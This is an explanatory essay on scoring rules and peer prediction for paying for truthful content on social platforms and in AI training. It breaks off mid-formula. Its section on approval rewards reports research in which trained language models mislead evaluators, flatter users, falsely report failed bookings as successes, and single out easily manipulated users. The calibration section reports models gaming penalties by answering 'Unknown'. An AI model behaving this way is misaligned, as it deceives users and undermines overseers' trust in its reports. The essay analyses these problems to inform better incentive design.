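# Rewarding Truthful Content Without a Timely Verifier: Scoring Rules and Peer Prediction for Human Creators and AI Systems

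## Why truthful content is hard to pay for before it is checked

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that writes rules of payment, voting and exchange for people who know things the rule-maker does not and who may say whatever pays them best. One of its problems is how to pay for information that nobody can verify when payment is made. Two families of methods address this problem. Proper scoring rules pay a person for a stated probability once the outcome is known. Peer prediction needs no outcome, because it pays for each report according to its statistical relation to other people's reports. Economists first had forecasters, survey respondents and product reviewers in mind, but the same problem now faces platforms that pay creators for posts and videos and laboratories that train AI systems on feedback. Both give enormous numbers of rewards without knowing the ground truth, meaning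 the correct answer as a trusted check would establish it.

### The reward comes first

A post does most of its earning soon after it is published. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) counted how often individual tweets appeared on users' screens. The median tweet received half of all its views in about 80 minutes, and after a day about 95% of tweets received almost no further views. Posts that attract fact-checkers last longer, but not by much. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) followed 237,677 such posts on X (formerly Twitter) and found that they reached half of their 36-hour total of reposts in about six hours. News videos are slower still. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) reports that they take 4 to 15 hours on average, depending on the country, to reach half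 of their first-day views.

On X, a check usually arrives after most of the reposting is over, if it arrives at all. It usually takes the form of a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and that the platform displays only when raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Chuai and colleagues found that notes appeared 61.4 hours after the post on average, with a median of 18.1 hours, and that only 10.1% of notes ever appeared. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) put the average at 65.7 hours in data running to May 2025. Health claims fare no better. According to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), the median misleading health post gets its first note after 10.4 hours, the note takes another 7.2 hours to get a verdict, and 87.9% of notes never get enough votes for one. Notes that were displayed still helped, with further reposts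 falling by an estimated 62% in Chuai's study.

AI has narrowed the gap. X has let AI programs draft notes since September 2025, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of helpful notes displayed each day has since risen by 86%. The programs draw candidate posts from several feeds. The median post is 185 minutes old when it enters the broadest feed and 604 minutes old when it enters the narrowest, which holds the posts that users most want checked. Because the broadest feed's median is within the six-hour half-life, a fast note can now appear before much of the post's audience has seen it, though human raters must first find the note helpful.

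Often no check arrives. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 93.1% of the false election claims NewsGuard had identified on X carried no Community Note. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that crowdsourced notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Both counts include only falsehoods that somebody had already caught, so they leave out claims that nobody has examined.

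So platforms give engagement rewards (payment or reach that grows with views, clicks, watch time, likes or replies) before anyone knows whether the content is true.

The same difficulty arises, at higher speed, when an AI system is trained. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often compute the score by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running the code. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) calls the remaining tasks "fuzzy" because nobody can easily and objectively verify them, and adds that even where people could judge the answers, models produce them too fast for people to keep up. Developers therefore rely on a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human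 judgments, or on a language model acting as judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that the resulting scores remain proxies for the intended objective. Such an approval reward, which rests on human or model judgments with no check of correctness, changes the model within a single training step, so if someone discovers a month later that the answer was wrong, the model has already been adjusted.

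*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same readings but no record of sunshine. They can reward correct answers about rain but not about sunshine, because feedback cannot depend directly on something they do not observe. A platform paying for a post has the same problem when it cannot observe whether the post's claim is true. Rewards that don't depend on truth distort content differently in the two cases. A creator can notice what pays and choose to supply it, whereas training strengthens whatever scored well, even if the model notices nothing.

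Economists describe both cases as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants information that only the agents have and must write a contract without seeing it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, sorts such problems by whether and when the principal will observe the truth. Next quarter's sales will soon be public. The effects of a policy that a government did not adopt can never be observed, and a forecast for the next century can be checked only after everyone involved has died. Sometimes the truth is observed but makes the reward worthless. An employee whose pay depends on the firm's survival, for example, has an incentive to report a zero risk of bankruptcy. Online content includes claims of all these kinds, often on the same page. Lehmann advises scoring reports against the truth wherever it is available and comparing reporters with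 each other only where it is not.

### Honesty, informativeness and truth

"Truthful content" can mean three things that are easily confused. A person is honest if they say what they believe. A report is informative if the reporter has looked and the report depends on what they found. A statement is true if it is right about the world. A doctor who sincerely repeats a mistake from a textbook is honest but wrong, while a rumour invented by a swindler may happen to be true.

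*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that honesty and accuracy are distinct in language models too. It put each model under pressure to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believed. A statement that contradicted the model's own belief counted as a lie, while accuracy measured whether the belief matched the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Newer systems have replaced all of those models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the opposite trends are reason enough not to assume that rewarding one quality rewards the other.

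Friedl and colleagues go further. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern a model can learn, every agent that performs optimally under this feedback gives the answer the evaluator would believe rather than the one the agent itself believes. If the feedback during training is flawless, this outcome is no longer certain, but training may still produce such an agent as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training data and the training method has no preference between equally capable agents.

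Informativeness gets less attention than the other two, and it is the easiest of the three to lose. A reviewer who marks every post "supported" without opening it has no finding to conceal. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls this strategy uninformed because its reports follow the same distribution whatever there was to see. The paper requires a payment scheme to give people a strict incentive to make the effort of looking and no incentive to misreport afterwards. A flat fee meets the second requirement but not the first. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) points out that if every answer earns a dollar, some people will answer many questions without thinking about any of them. Lehmann likewise argues that a rational respondent will not look if looking takes any effort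 and adds nothing to the pay.

Peer prediction is meant to elicit reports that are honest and informative about whatever the reporter observed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models and states explicitly that its scores penalise both deceptive answers and answers that leave information out. Peer prediction rewards truth indirectly, since honest reports will track the world if the reporters' observations do.

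### Signals, priors and equilibria

A signal is what a reporter privately observes or concludes, a report is what the reporter submits, and a strategy is a rule for choosing the report given the signal. For two possible signals, yes and no, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) lists four strategies that involve no randomness: report the signal honestly, report its opposite, always say yes, or always say no. Only the first two require the reporter to obtain a signal.

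The common prior assumption is that all reporters start with the same probabilities for the state of the world and for the signals each state produces. It lets a reporter infer from their own signal what someone else probably saw, and the simplest peer-prediction schemes depend on that inference. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of their guarantee for reporters with differing priors, if the pool of reporters is large and diverse. When reporters answer several similar questions, Kong's scheme lets them hold different priors as long as they all regard the questions as alike beforehand.

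In a truthful equilibrium, everyone reports their signal honestly and nobody gains by deviating alone. This only makes honesty the best choice if the others are honest, and the same payment rule may have other equilibria, such as one in which everybody says yes. Under a dominantly truthful mechanism, honest reporting earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the others do. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) lists intermediate guarantees, such as strong truthfulness, under which honest reporting is an equilibrium that pays strictly more than anything except a consistent relabelling of the answers. But when examining the content takes effort, even a dominantly truthful mechanism can't make it worthwhile if nobody else is doing it, as Kong notes, because the other reports then contain no useful information to compare with.

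All these definitions assume that reporters care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues say this rules out a diner who slants a review to send customers to a favourite restaurant. The restriction is more serious for political posts than for restaurant reviews, because researchers have warned that note-writers may be targeting their opponents.

### One post and its reviewers

Jurca and Faltings explain their model with a customer who hires a plumber of unknown quality. The model also fits a post whose truth is unknown. Suppose a post makes a claim that is true with probability 0.8. Several reviewers examine the claim separately, and each finds it either "supported" or "unsupported". A reviewer finds it "supported" with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The findings are independent, given whether the claim is true. Everyone knows these probabilities, but nobody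 knows whether the claim is true.

The overall share of "supported" findings comes from adding the two ways of reaching one:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70

Bayes' rule then gives each reviewer's belief. True claims account for 0.64 of the 0.70 probability of a "supported" finding, so a reviewer who finds "supported" assigns the claim a 0.64 / 0.70 = 0.914 probability of being true. True claims account for 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the 0.30 probability of an "unsupported" finding, so a reviewer who finds "unsupported" still assigns the claim a 0.16 / 0.30 = 0.533 probability of being true.

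From these beliefs each reviewer can work out what a peer is likely to find. After "supported", the chance that the peer also finds "supported" is

0.914 × 0.8 + 0.086 × 0.3 = 0.757

and after "unsupported" it is

0.533 × 0.8 + 0.467 × 0.3 = 0.567

| Reviewer's finding | How often | Belief that the claim is true | Chance that a peer finds "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 0.70 | 0.914 | 0.757 |
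| "Unsupported" | 0.30 | 0.533 | 0.567 |

A reviewer who finds "unsupported" still puts the chance that a peer will find "supported" at 0.567, so an honest dissenter expects to be contradicted. In Jurca and Faltings's plumber example, a customer who gets bad work puts the chance that the next customer gets good work at only 0.39, so each customer's own experience is also the best guess at somebody else's. The reviewer's finding does still change the expectation. The chance that the peer will find "supported" is 0.70 before the reviewer looks, and it falls to 0.567 after a finding of "unsupported" or rises to 0.757 after "supported". Peer prediction can use that difference.

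The wording of the question also matters. If reviewers are asked whether the claim is true, even the dissenter, who puts the probability at 0.533, would honestly answer yes. The reviewers' disagreement is visible only if they report their findings or their probabilities. That disagreement is useful because two independent findings of "unsupported" lower the probability that the claim is true to 0.246. Correctness on single posts, however, is a poor measure of who has checked. A reviewer who marks every post "supported" is right on 80% of such posts, while a diligent reviewer's findings match the truth 78% of the time (0.64 + 0.2 × 0.7).

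The same pattern of reports could arise if the claim were true with probability only 0.2 and reviewers found "supported" for 30% of true claims and 80% of false ones, perhaps because people who fabricate claims take more care with their footnotes. Reviewers would still find "supported" 70% of the time, and a peer would still find "supported" with probability 0.757 when the reviewer did and 0.567 when the reviewer did not. Reviewers who mistakenly assumed the original probabilities would report just as honestly and receive the same payments. But a claim found "supported" would now have only a 0.086 probability of being true, and no scheme that uses only the reports could distinguish the two cases.

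## What engagement and approval rewards pay for

Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, and 60% of the money went to Reels, its videos, according to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026). Meta also announced there that it would put still more emphasis on engagement and watch time. ABC News Verify, the verification team of Australia's public broadcaster, counted about 16.2 million paid accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, so the average account received only about $185 for the year. X discloses less about its totals, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X is paying premium subscribers, but there is a catch* quotes Musk's 2023 announcement of a first block of $5 million.

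### How a view becomes a payment

Facebook pays creators by the "qualified view". Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026) explains that reactions, comments and shares can also increase a post's distribution, and so its paid views. Meta shows creators their approximate earnings per 1,000 qualified views, but *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) notes that it does not publish the weights behind them.

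In September 2026, X replaced its *Creator Revenue Sharing* scheme with the *Original Content Rewards Program*. Mercante (2026) reports in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that the old scheme paid people even for copying other users' posts or provoking readers on purpose. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that in July, X detected 1.5 million stolen posts in a single pay cycle. The new program excludes copied posts but still pays by the view.

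| Scheme | What earns money | What else affects the payment | What earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Content Monetization | Qualified views | Watch time, engagement, viewer's region, originality | Repeat views, views under five seconds, content that breaks Meta's policies |
| X Creator Revenue Sharing (until 7 September 2026) | Views by verified users in the Home timeline | Viewer's subscription tier, format of the post | Posts by accounts with under 5 million views in three months |
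| X Original Content Rewards (from 8 September 2026) | One view per paying subscriber in the Home timeline, with at least half the post visible | No further factors listed | Copied or automated posts, misleading content, posts with a helpful Community Note |
| TikTok Creator Rewards | Qualified views in the For You feed, once a video has 1,000 | Watch time, completion, searches, engagement, location, advertising value | Copied videos, videos under a minute |

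In all four schemes, pay rises with attention, and truth affects pay only if someone finds a falsehood and the platform then withholds the money. A rough calculation suggests that this threat is small. Suppose one false post in ten eventually gets a Community Note, about the share of proposed notes that Chuai and colleagues saw displayed, and that X stops paying when the note appears. Notes usually appear after most of the reposting is over, so less than half of the audience has yet to see the post. The author's expected loss is therefore under 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% of the post's earnings. If X cancelled the whole payment instead, the expected loss would be 10%, and a false claim that drew 12% more views than a true one would still earn more on average.

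### Who has been paid

Suspending an account would cost its owner far more than losing one payment, if platforms did it reliably. The best test of whether they do comes from Bosnia, where two organisations examined some 290 Facebook pages that one of Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged more than ten times each. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Banned but still paid* that 51 of the pages had been enrolled in a payment scheme at some point and that Meta had invited another nine to the current one. Of the accounts that Meta did restrict, 84% regained access to payments, more than half of them within a month. Some pages collected as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments, according to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *New Report*. Meta does not publish who earns what, so the researchers reconstructed enrolment from a database of disclosures and could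 not tell how much any false post had earned.

*Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) describes a Philippine case in which a page created in April 2026 was posting AI-generated videos within two weeks. In the videos, a newsreader promised parents a school grant that did not exist. Six clips, each uploaded twice, drew more than 1.5 million views. Docot found at least five other pages that had active payment status and had repeatedly posted disinformation.

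Despite these cases, broader counts show that platforms pay high-credibility sources more often than low-credibility ones, though they still pay about half of the latter. Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* compared eligible accounts across platforms in Europe. On Facebook, 68.3% of high-credibility pages earned money, against 41.7% of low-credibility ones. On YouTube, the shares were 75.0% and 55.6%.

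### What X's ranking rewards

Payment depends on views, and on X an algorithm largely decides who gets them. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the version X published in 2023 and calibrated a simulation of it on 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. For each user, the algorithm gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to reply to, repost or like each one, and adds these predictions into a single score. Li and Gao trace the advantage of unreliable sources to the adding of these predictions.

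The published weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Take a post with predicted probabilities of 0.10 for a reply, 0.10 for a repost and 0.20 for a like. Leaving other reactions aside, it scores

13.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.55

A post that hardly anyone will answer but many will pass on, with probabilities of 0.04, 0.60 and 0.82, scores

13.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 1.55

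One-click reactions can thus make up for missing replies, even though Li and Gao treat replies as more thoughtful. This benefits unreliable sources because their engagement is weighted more toward one-click reactions. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies accounted for 33.0% of combined replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones.

On X, posts that linked to low-credibility sources received on average only a third as many views as posts that linked to high-credibility ones. Their advantage is relative to a different rule that Li and Gao tested in simulation, which shrinks a post's score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. That rule cut the low-credibility share of exposure by 5.0% at a moderate threshold and by 8.2% at the strictest. Changing the weights but keeping the additive score mostly backfired, with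 74.3% of the 2,083 sets of weights widening the gap. The weights that X published in August 2026, which lowered the weight on replies to 5.0, left the gap statistically unchanged.

All these figures concern sources, because Li and Gao labelled each post by the website it linked to. The pattern disappeared when they examined individual claims. A language model rated 400 of the posts, and the new rule demoted the misleading ones no more than the rest. Another 851 posts had Community Notes, nearly all of which called them misleading. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes. Li and Gao conclude that engagement predictions carry little information about whether a claim is true. If that holds elsewhere, reweighting likes and replies will not turn an engagement reward into a reward for truth.

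### Does the reward change what people post?

Most of the evidence on this is correlational. *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (AFP, 2026) describes a group of Facebook pages, managed from Vietnam, that began in 2025 as Australian sports fan pages with occasional falsehoods. Several later switched entirely to Australian politics, with links to AI-written articles surrounded by advertisements. The owners appear to have switched for the money, but nobody knows what they would have posted without it. The Bosnian study has the same limitation, since it shows whom Meta paid but not what the payments changed.

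Causal evidence exists for the effects of attention, though not of cash. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that people whose outraged posts received likes and shares expressed more outrage later. Two experiments with 240 people, in which the researchers controlled the feedback, gave the same result. This work did not measure falsehood or test payments. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a before-and-after study of the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo, found that the number of contributors and their output rose sharply around the time payments for corrections began, while engagement per correction fell below forecast.

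Platform payouts may also be the smaller part of creators' incentive. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a projection that these payouts will provide 24.4% of American creators' social media income in 2026, and sponsors 59%. It also cites research finding that anonymous Reddit users with little prospect of pay or fame post more when they get more attention. A platform that paid for accuracy but still distributed posts by engagement would leave most of the reward for engagement in place.

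### Approval as a training signal

An AI model trained on human approval faces a similar incentive, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the same rates at which the reviewers in the running example find true and false claims "supported". A model that is right half of the time wins approval for 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% of its answers. There are two ways to improve on this:

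- Raise accuracy to 60%. Approval rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%.
- Leave accuracy at 50% and make wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve half of them. Approval rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%.

Training reinforces whichever change scores higher, which here is making errors more convincing. Approval also becomes a worse guide to correctness, as the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 73% to 62%. Better accuracy would have raised it to 80%.

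Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training on approval. The evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose solutions the researchers already knew. After the training, the models convinced more people but solved no more of the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. Without being asked to mislead, the models learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

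Approval rewards are best known for producing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model agrees with the user's opinion, praises weak work, or gives up a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, and that participants in experiments rewarded this by rating the flattering answers higher in quality.

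Ratings from ordinary users may be riskier than ratings from paid evaluators, because a model can learn which users are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the booking setting, for example, a model learned to report success when the booking had failed. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on average users would have missed the problem.

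A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Tests with a small group of users had looked good before the release, as one would expect if those users also liked flattery.

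In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) combined engagement and approval by training models to compete for an audience. For each of 1,024 news articles, a model wrote two social media posts. Twenty readers, simulated by a language model with different personas, saw only the posts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice and, in a variant, also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They then had another language model compare posts about new articles with the articles.

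| Model | Posts with disinformation before training | After training on choices | After training on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Qwen's increase amounts to about 49 false posts in 1,024, up from 17. Llama's disinformation fell even though its posts also became more popular, so competing for an audience does not always increase disinformation. Across all the tasks, which included sales pitches and election campaigns, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, mostly by a percentage point or two. The readers were simulated, but real people shared some of their preferences. In a test of the sales pitches, people chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time.

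Wen's study provides the strongest evidence of these experiments because real people did the judging and the researchers knew the right answers. All of the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the incentive applies to any generation of model as long as evaluators keep approving errors they cannot detect.

### The case for engagement

Any replacement for engagement would lose some of its advantages. Engagement data arrives within minutes and costs the platform almost nothing to collect. It is also hard to fake in bulk under X's newer rules, which count one view per paying subscriber, so a fraudster would have to buy a subscription for every extra view. The 1.5 million stolen posts suggest that people find it easier to steal content than to fake views.

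Engagement also measures something viewers value. In Chen and colleagues' model, exposure motivates creators to work harder, which improves their content and attracts still more viewers. The argument is convincing for music, jokes and cookery, where viewers are the best judges of the result and can judge it immediately. It is weaker for content that provokes anger, since Li and Gao cite an audit which found that X's timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. For factual claims, the argument requires viewers to notice falsehoods before they click, and most have no way to do that.

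Defenders can answer that audiences learn over time to leave sources that have misled them, so engagement comes to reflect a reputation for accuracy. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, considers the risk to their reputation a main reason people tell the truth at all, and notes that misinformation makes up a fairly small part of most people's news. But reposting weakens the penalty, because someone who shares a falsehood can deny having vouched for it. When Donald Trump was challenged about invented crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account, he replied, "All it was is a retweet." A page like the Philippine one, a few weeks old and easily replaced, also has no reputation to lose.

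## Proper scoring rules when the outcome comes late or never

Reputation punishes falsehood only roughly, and only for people who stay long enough for an audience to remember them. A scoring rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that makes the penalty exact by calculating a payment from a stated probability and the eventual outcome.

### Why the honest probability earns most

Let q be the probability that a reviewer states for a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. Two rules are in common use:

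- The quadratic rule, usually called the Brier score after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, pays 1 − (q − y)².
- The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a reviewer's expected score is higher for the probability they believe than for any other. For the Brier score the proof is short. A reviewer who believes the claim is true with probability p and states q expects to lose

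p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

from the maximum score of 1. The reviewer has no control over p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honesty is the unique best choice.

In the running example, a reviewer who finds a claim "unsupported" believes it is true with probability 0.533. Suppose this reviewer is tempted to state 0.9, perhaps because confident posts attract more readers. A statement of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.19 if it is false, so the reviewer expects

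0.533 × 0.99 + 0.467 × 0.19 = 0.617

Stating 0.533 would score 0.751 on average. Exaggerating to 0.9 lowers that average by 0.134, which is (0.9 − 0.533)². Under the logarithmic rule, the same exaggeration lowers the expected score from −0.691 to −1.131. That rule is much harsher at the extremes, since anyone who states 0 for a claim that proves true receives an infinite penalty. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) notes that its users therefore tend to restrict statements to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

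The Brier score rewards a reviewer for examining a post, whereas payment for correct verdicts favours one who marks every post "supported". A reviewer who reads nothing does best by stating 0.8 every time, which averages 0.840. The diligent reviewer expects 0.7 × 0.922 + 0.3 × 0.751 = 0.870. If each post pays up to a dollar, reading it adds only about three cents to the expected payment.

### Training models to state their confidence

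Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually pays a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs no more than an admission of ignorance, and models become overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q with each answer and added a Brier penalty. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

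c − (q − c)²

Damani and colleagues prove that a model doesn't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0 to escape the penalty. An answer with probability p of being correct earns at most p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating p as its confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Training on correctness alone produced an error of 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty cut it to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions not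 used in training, the penalty cut the error from 0.46 to 0.21. A later variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps this reward and also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a lot. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*) trained a smaller Qwen model on similar questions with several rewards and compared its accuracy under each.

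| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a doubled Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%. Hard questions fall below these thresholds most often, and performance on them dropped most. In some runs the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. If a platform paid creators for calibration alone, they could use the same trick by posting only claims that nobody doubts, each with a stated confidence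 of 0.99.

Forecasting is closer to the platform's problem, since the answer doesn't exist yet when the model makes its prediction. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and 100,000 generated ones. The model saw news headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was the Brier score. Forecasters usually quote this score as a loss, (q − y)², so lower is better and a constant answer of 50% gets 0.25. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

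Turtel and colleagues also found that a training algorithm can undermine a proper scoring rule. The standard version of their algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the model's answers to the same question, which shrinks the rare, heavy penalties that should deter overconfidence. With this division, 39.3% of the trained model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

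In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model also had to search the web for its own evidence. Training on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions mainly improved the model's calibration, reducing its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier loss of 0.254 was marginally better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. Both losses were slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would have scored. The questions were hard, chosen because bettors had not settled on an answer, but the bettors' prices still scored 0.189.

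All of this training needs the outcome. A proper scoring rule has nothing to say about a claim until someone supplies y.

### What delay does

Delaying payment weakens the incentives for both honesty and effort. Suppose a reviewer has a dollar at stake on a post but won't learn the score for a year. The reviewer values next year's dollar at 90 cents and sees a 50% chance of leaving the platform before then and forfeiting the money, so each dollar of score is worth 45 cents today. The honest report is still the best one, because delay shrinks every possible score by the same proportion. But the expected cost of stating 0.9 instead of 0.533 falls from 13.4 cents to 6.0, and the reward for reading the post falls from 3.0 cents to 1.4. If the bolder statement brings in ten cents of advertising money this week, a reviewer who would have been honest under prompt payment now exaggerates.

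Creators who expect to leave soon are even harder to influence. The owner of a disposable page like the Philippine one loses little by forfeiting next year's bonus, and a platform can't collect a fine from an abandoned account, so it would have to withhold part of the earnings from the start.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on forecasts of events that have not yet happened. Each evening their system gives a model 500 questions about the following day and stores its forecasts. The next evening it looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. Three small open models generally improved over eight days of training. If the lag were a year, the developers would probably replace the model before its first reward arrived. Most researchers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened, but they then have to keep the model from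 seeing the answers. Afifi and colleagues do this by putting three filters between the model and the web.

A single outcome also gives a noisy reward signal. If the claim in the running example proves true, the reviewer who stated 0.9 earns 0.99 and the honest reviewer earns 0.782. Honest reports earn more on average over many claims, but any one reward may reinforce exaggeration. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

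Then there are outcomes that never arrive. In Han's system an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the appointed time, even though the designers had picked events due the next day, and the system discarded them. Discarding looks harmless but can make a proper rule reward the wrong number. Suppose fact-checkers eventually settle 30% of false claims and only 10% of true ones, since they look mostly at what seems suspicious, and the platform pays only for settled claims. The reviewer who believes 0.533 should then state the probability that the claim is true given that somebody settles it:

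(0.533 × 0.1) / (0.533 × 0.1 + 0.467 × 0.3) = 0.276

So the reviewer now expects the highest payment from reporting 0.276, about half their actual belief. Turtel and colleagues guarded against a similar distortion in their test questions. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early if the event happens, so they kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

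The extreme case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the first batch of its questions has now resolved. The questions about extinction by 2100 are still decades from their deadline, and if humanity does go extinct, no forecaster will be alive to be rewarded.

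### Correcting a peer's answer for its errors

Suppose nobody will ever establish whether a claim is true, but a second reviewer has examined it. If the platform treated the second reviewer's finding as the outcome, the first would do best to report 0.567, the chance that the second finds the claim "supported", rather than 0.533, the chance that it is true. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the second reviewer's finding as an error-prone measurement of the truth and correcting for the errors.

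Let z be 1 if the peer finds "supported" and 0 otherwise. Let e⁺ be the probability that the peer rejects a true claim and e⁻ the probability that the peer accepts a false one. Starting from any strictly proper rule S(q, y), the surrogate scoring rule pays

if z = 1: [(1 − e⁻) S(q, 1) − e⁺ S(q, 0)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

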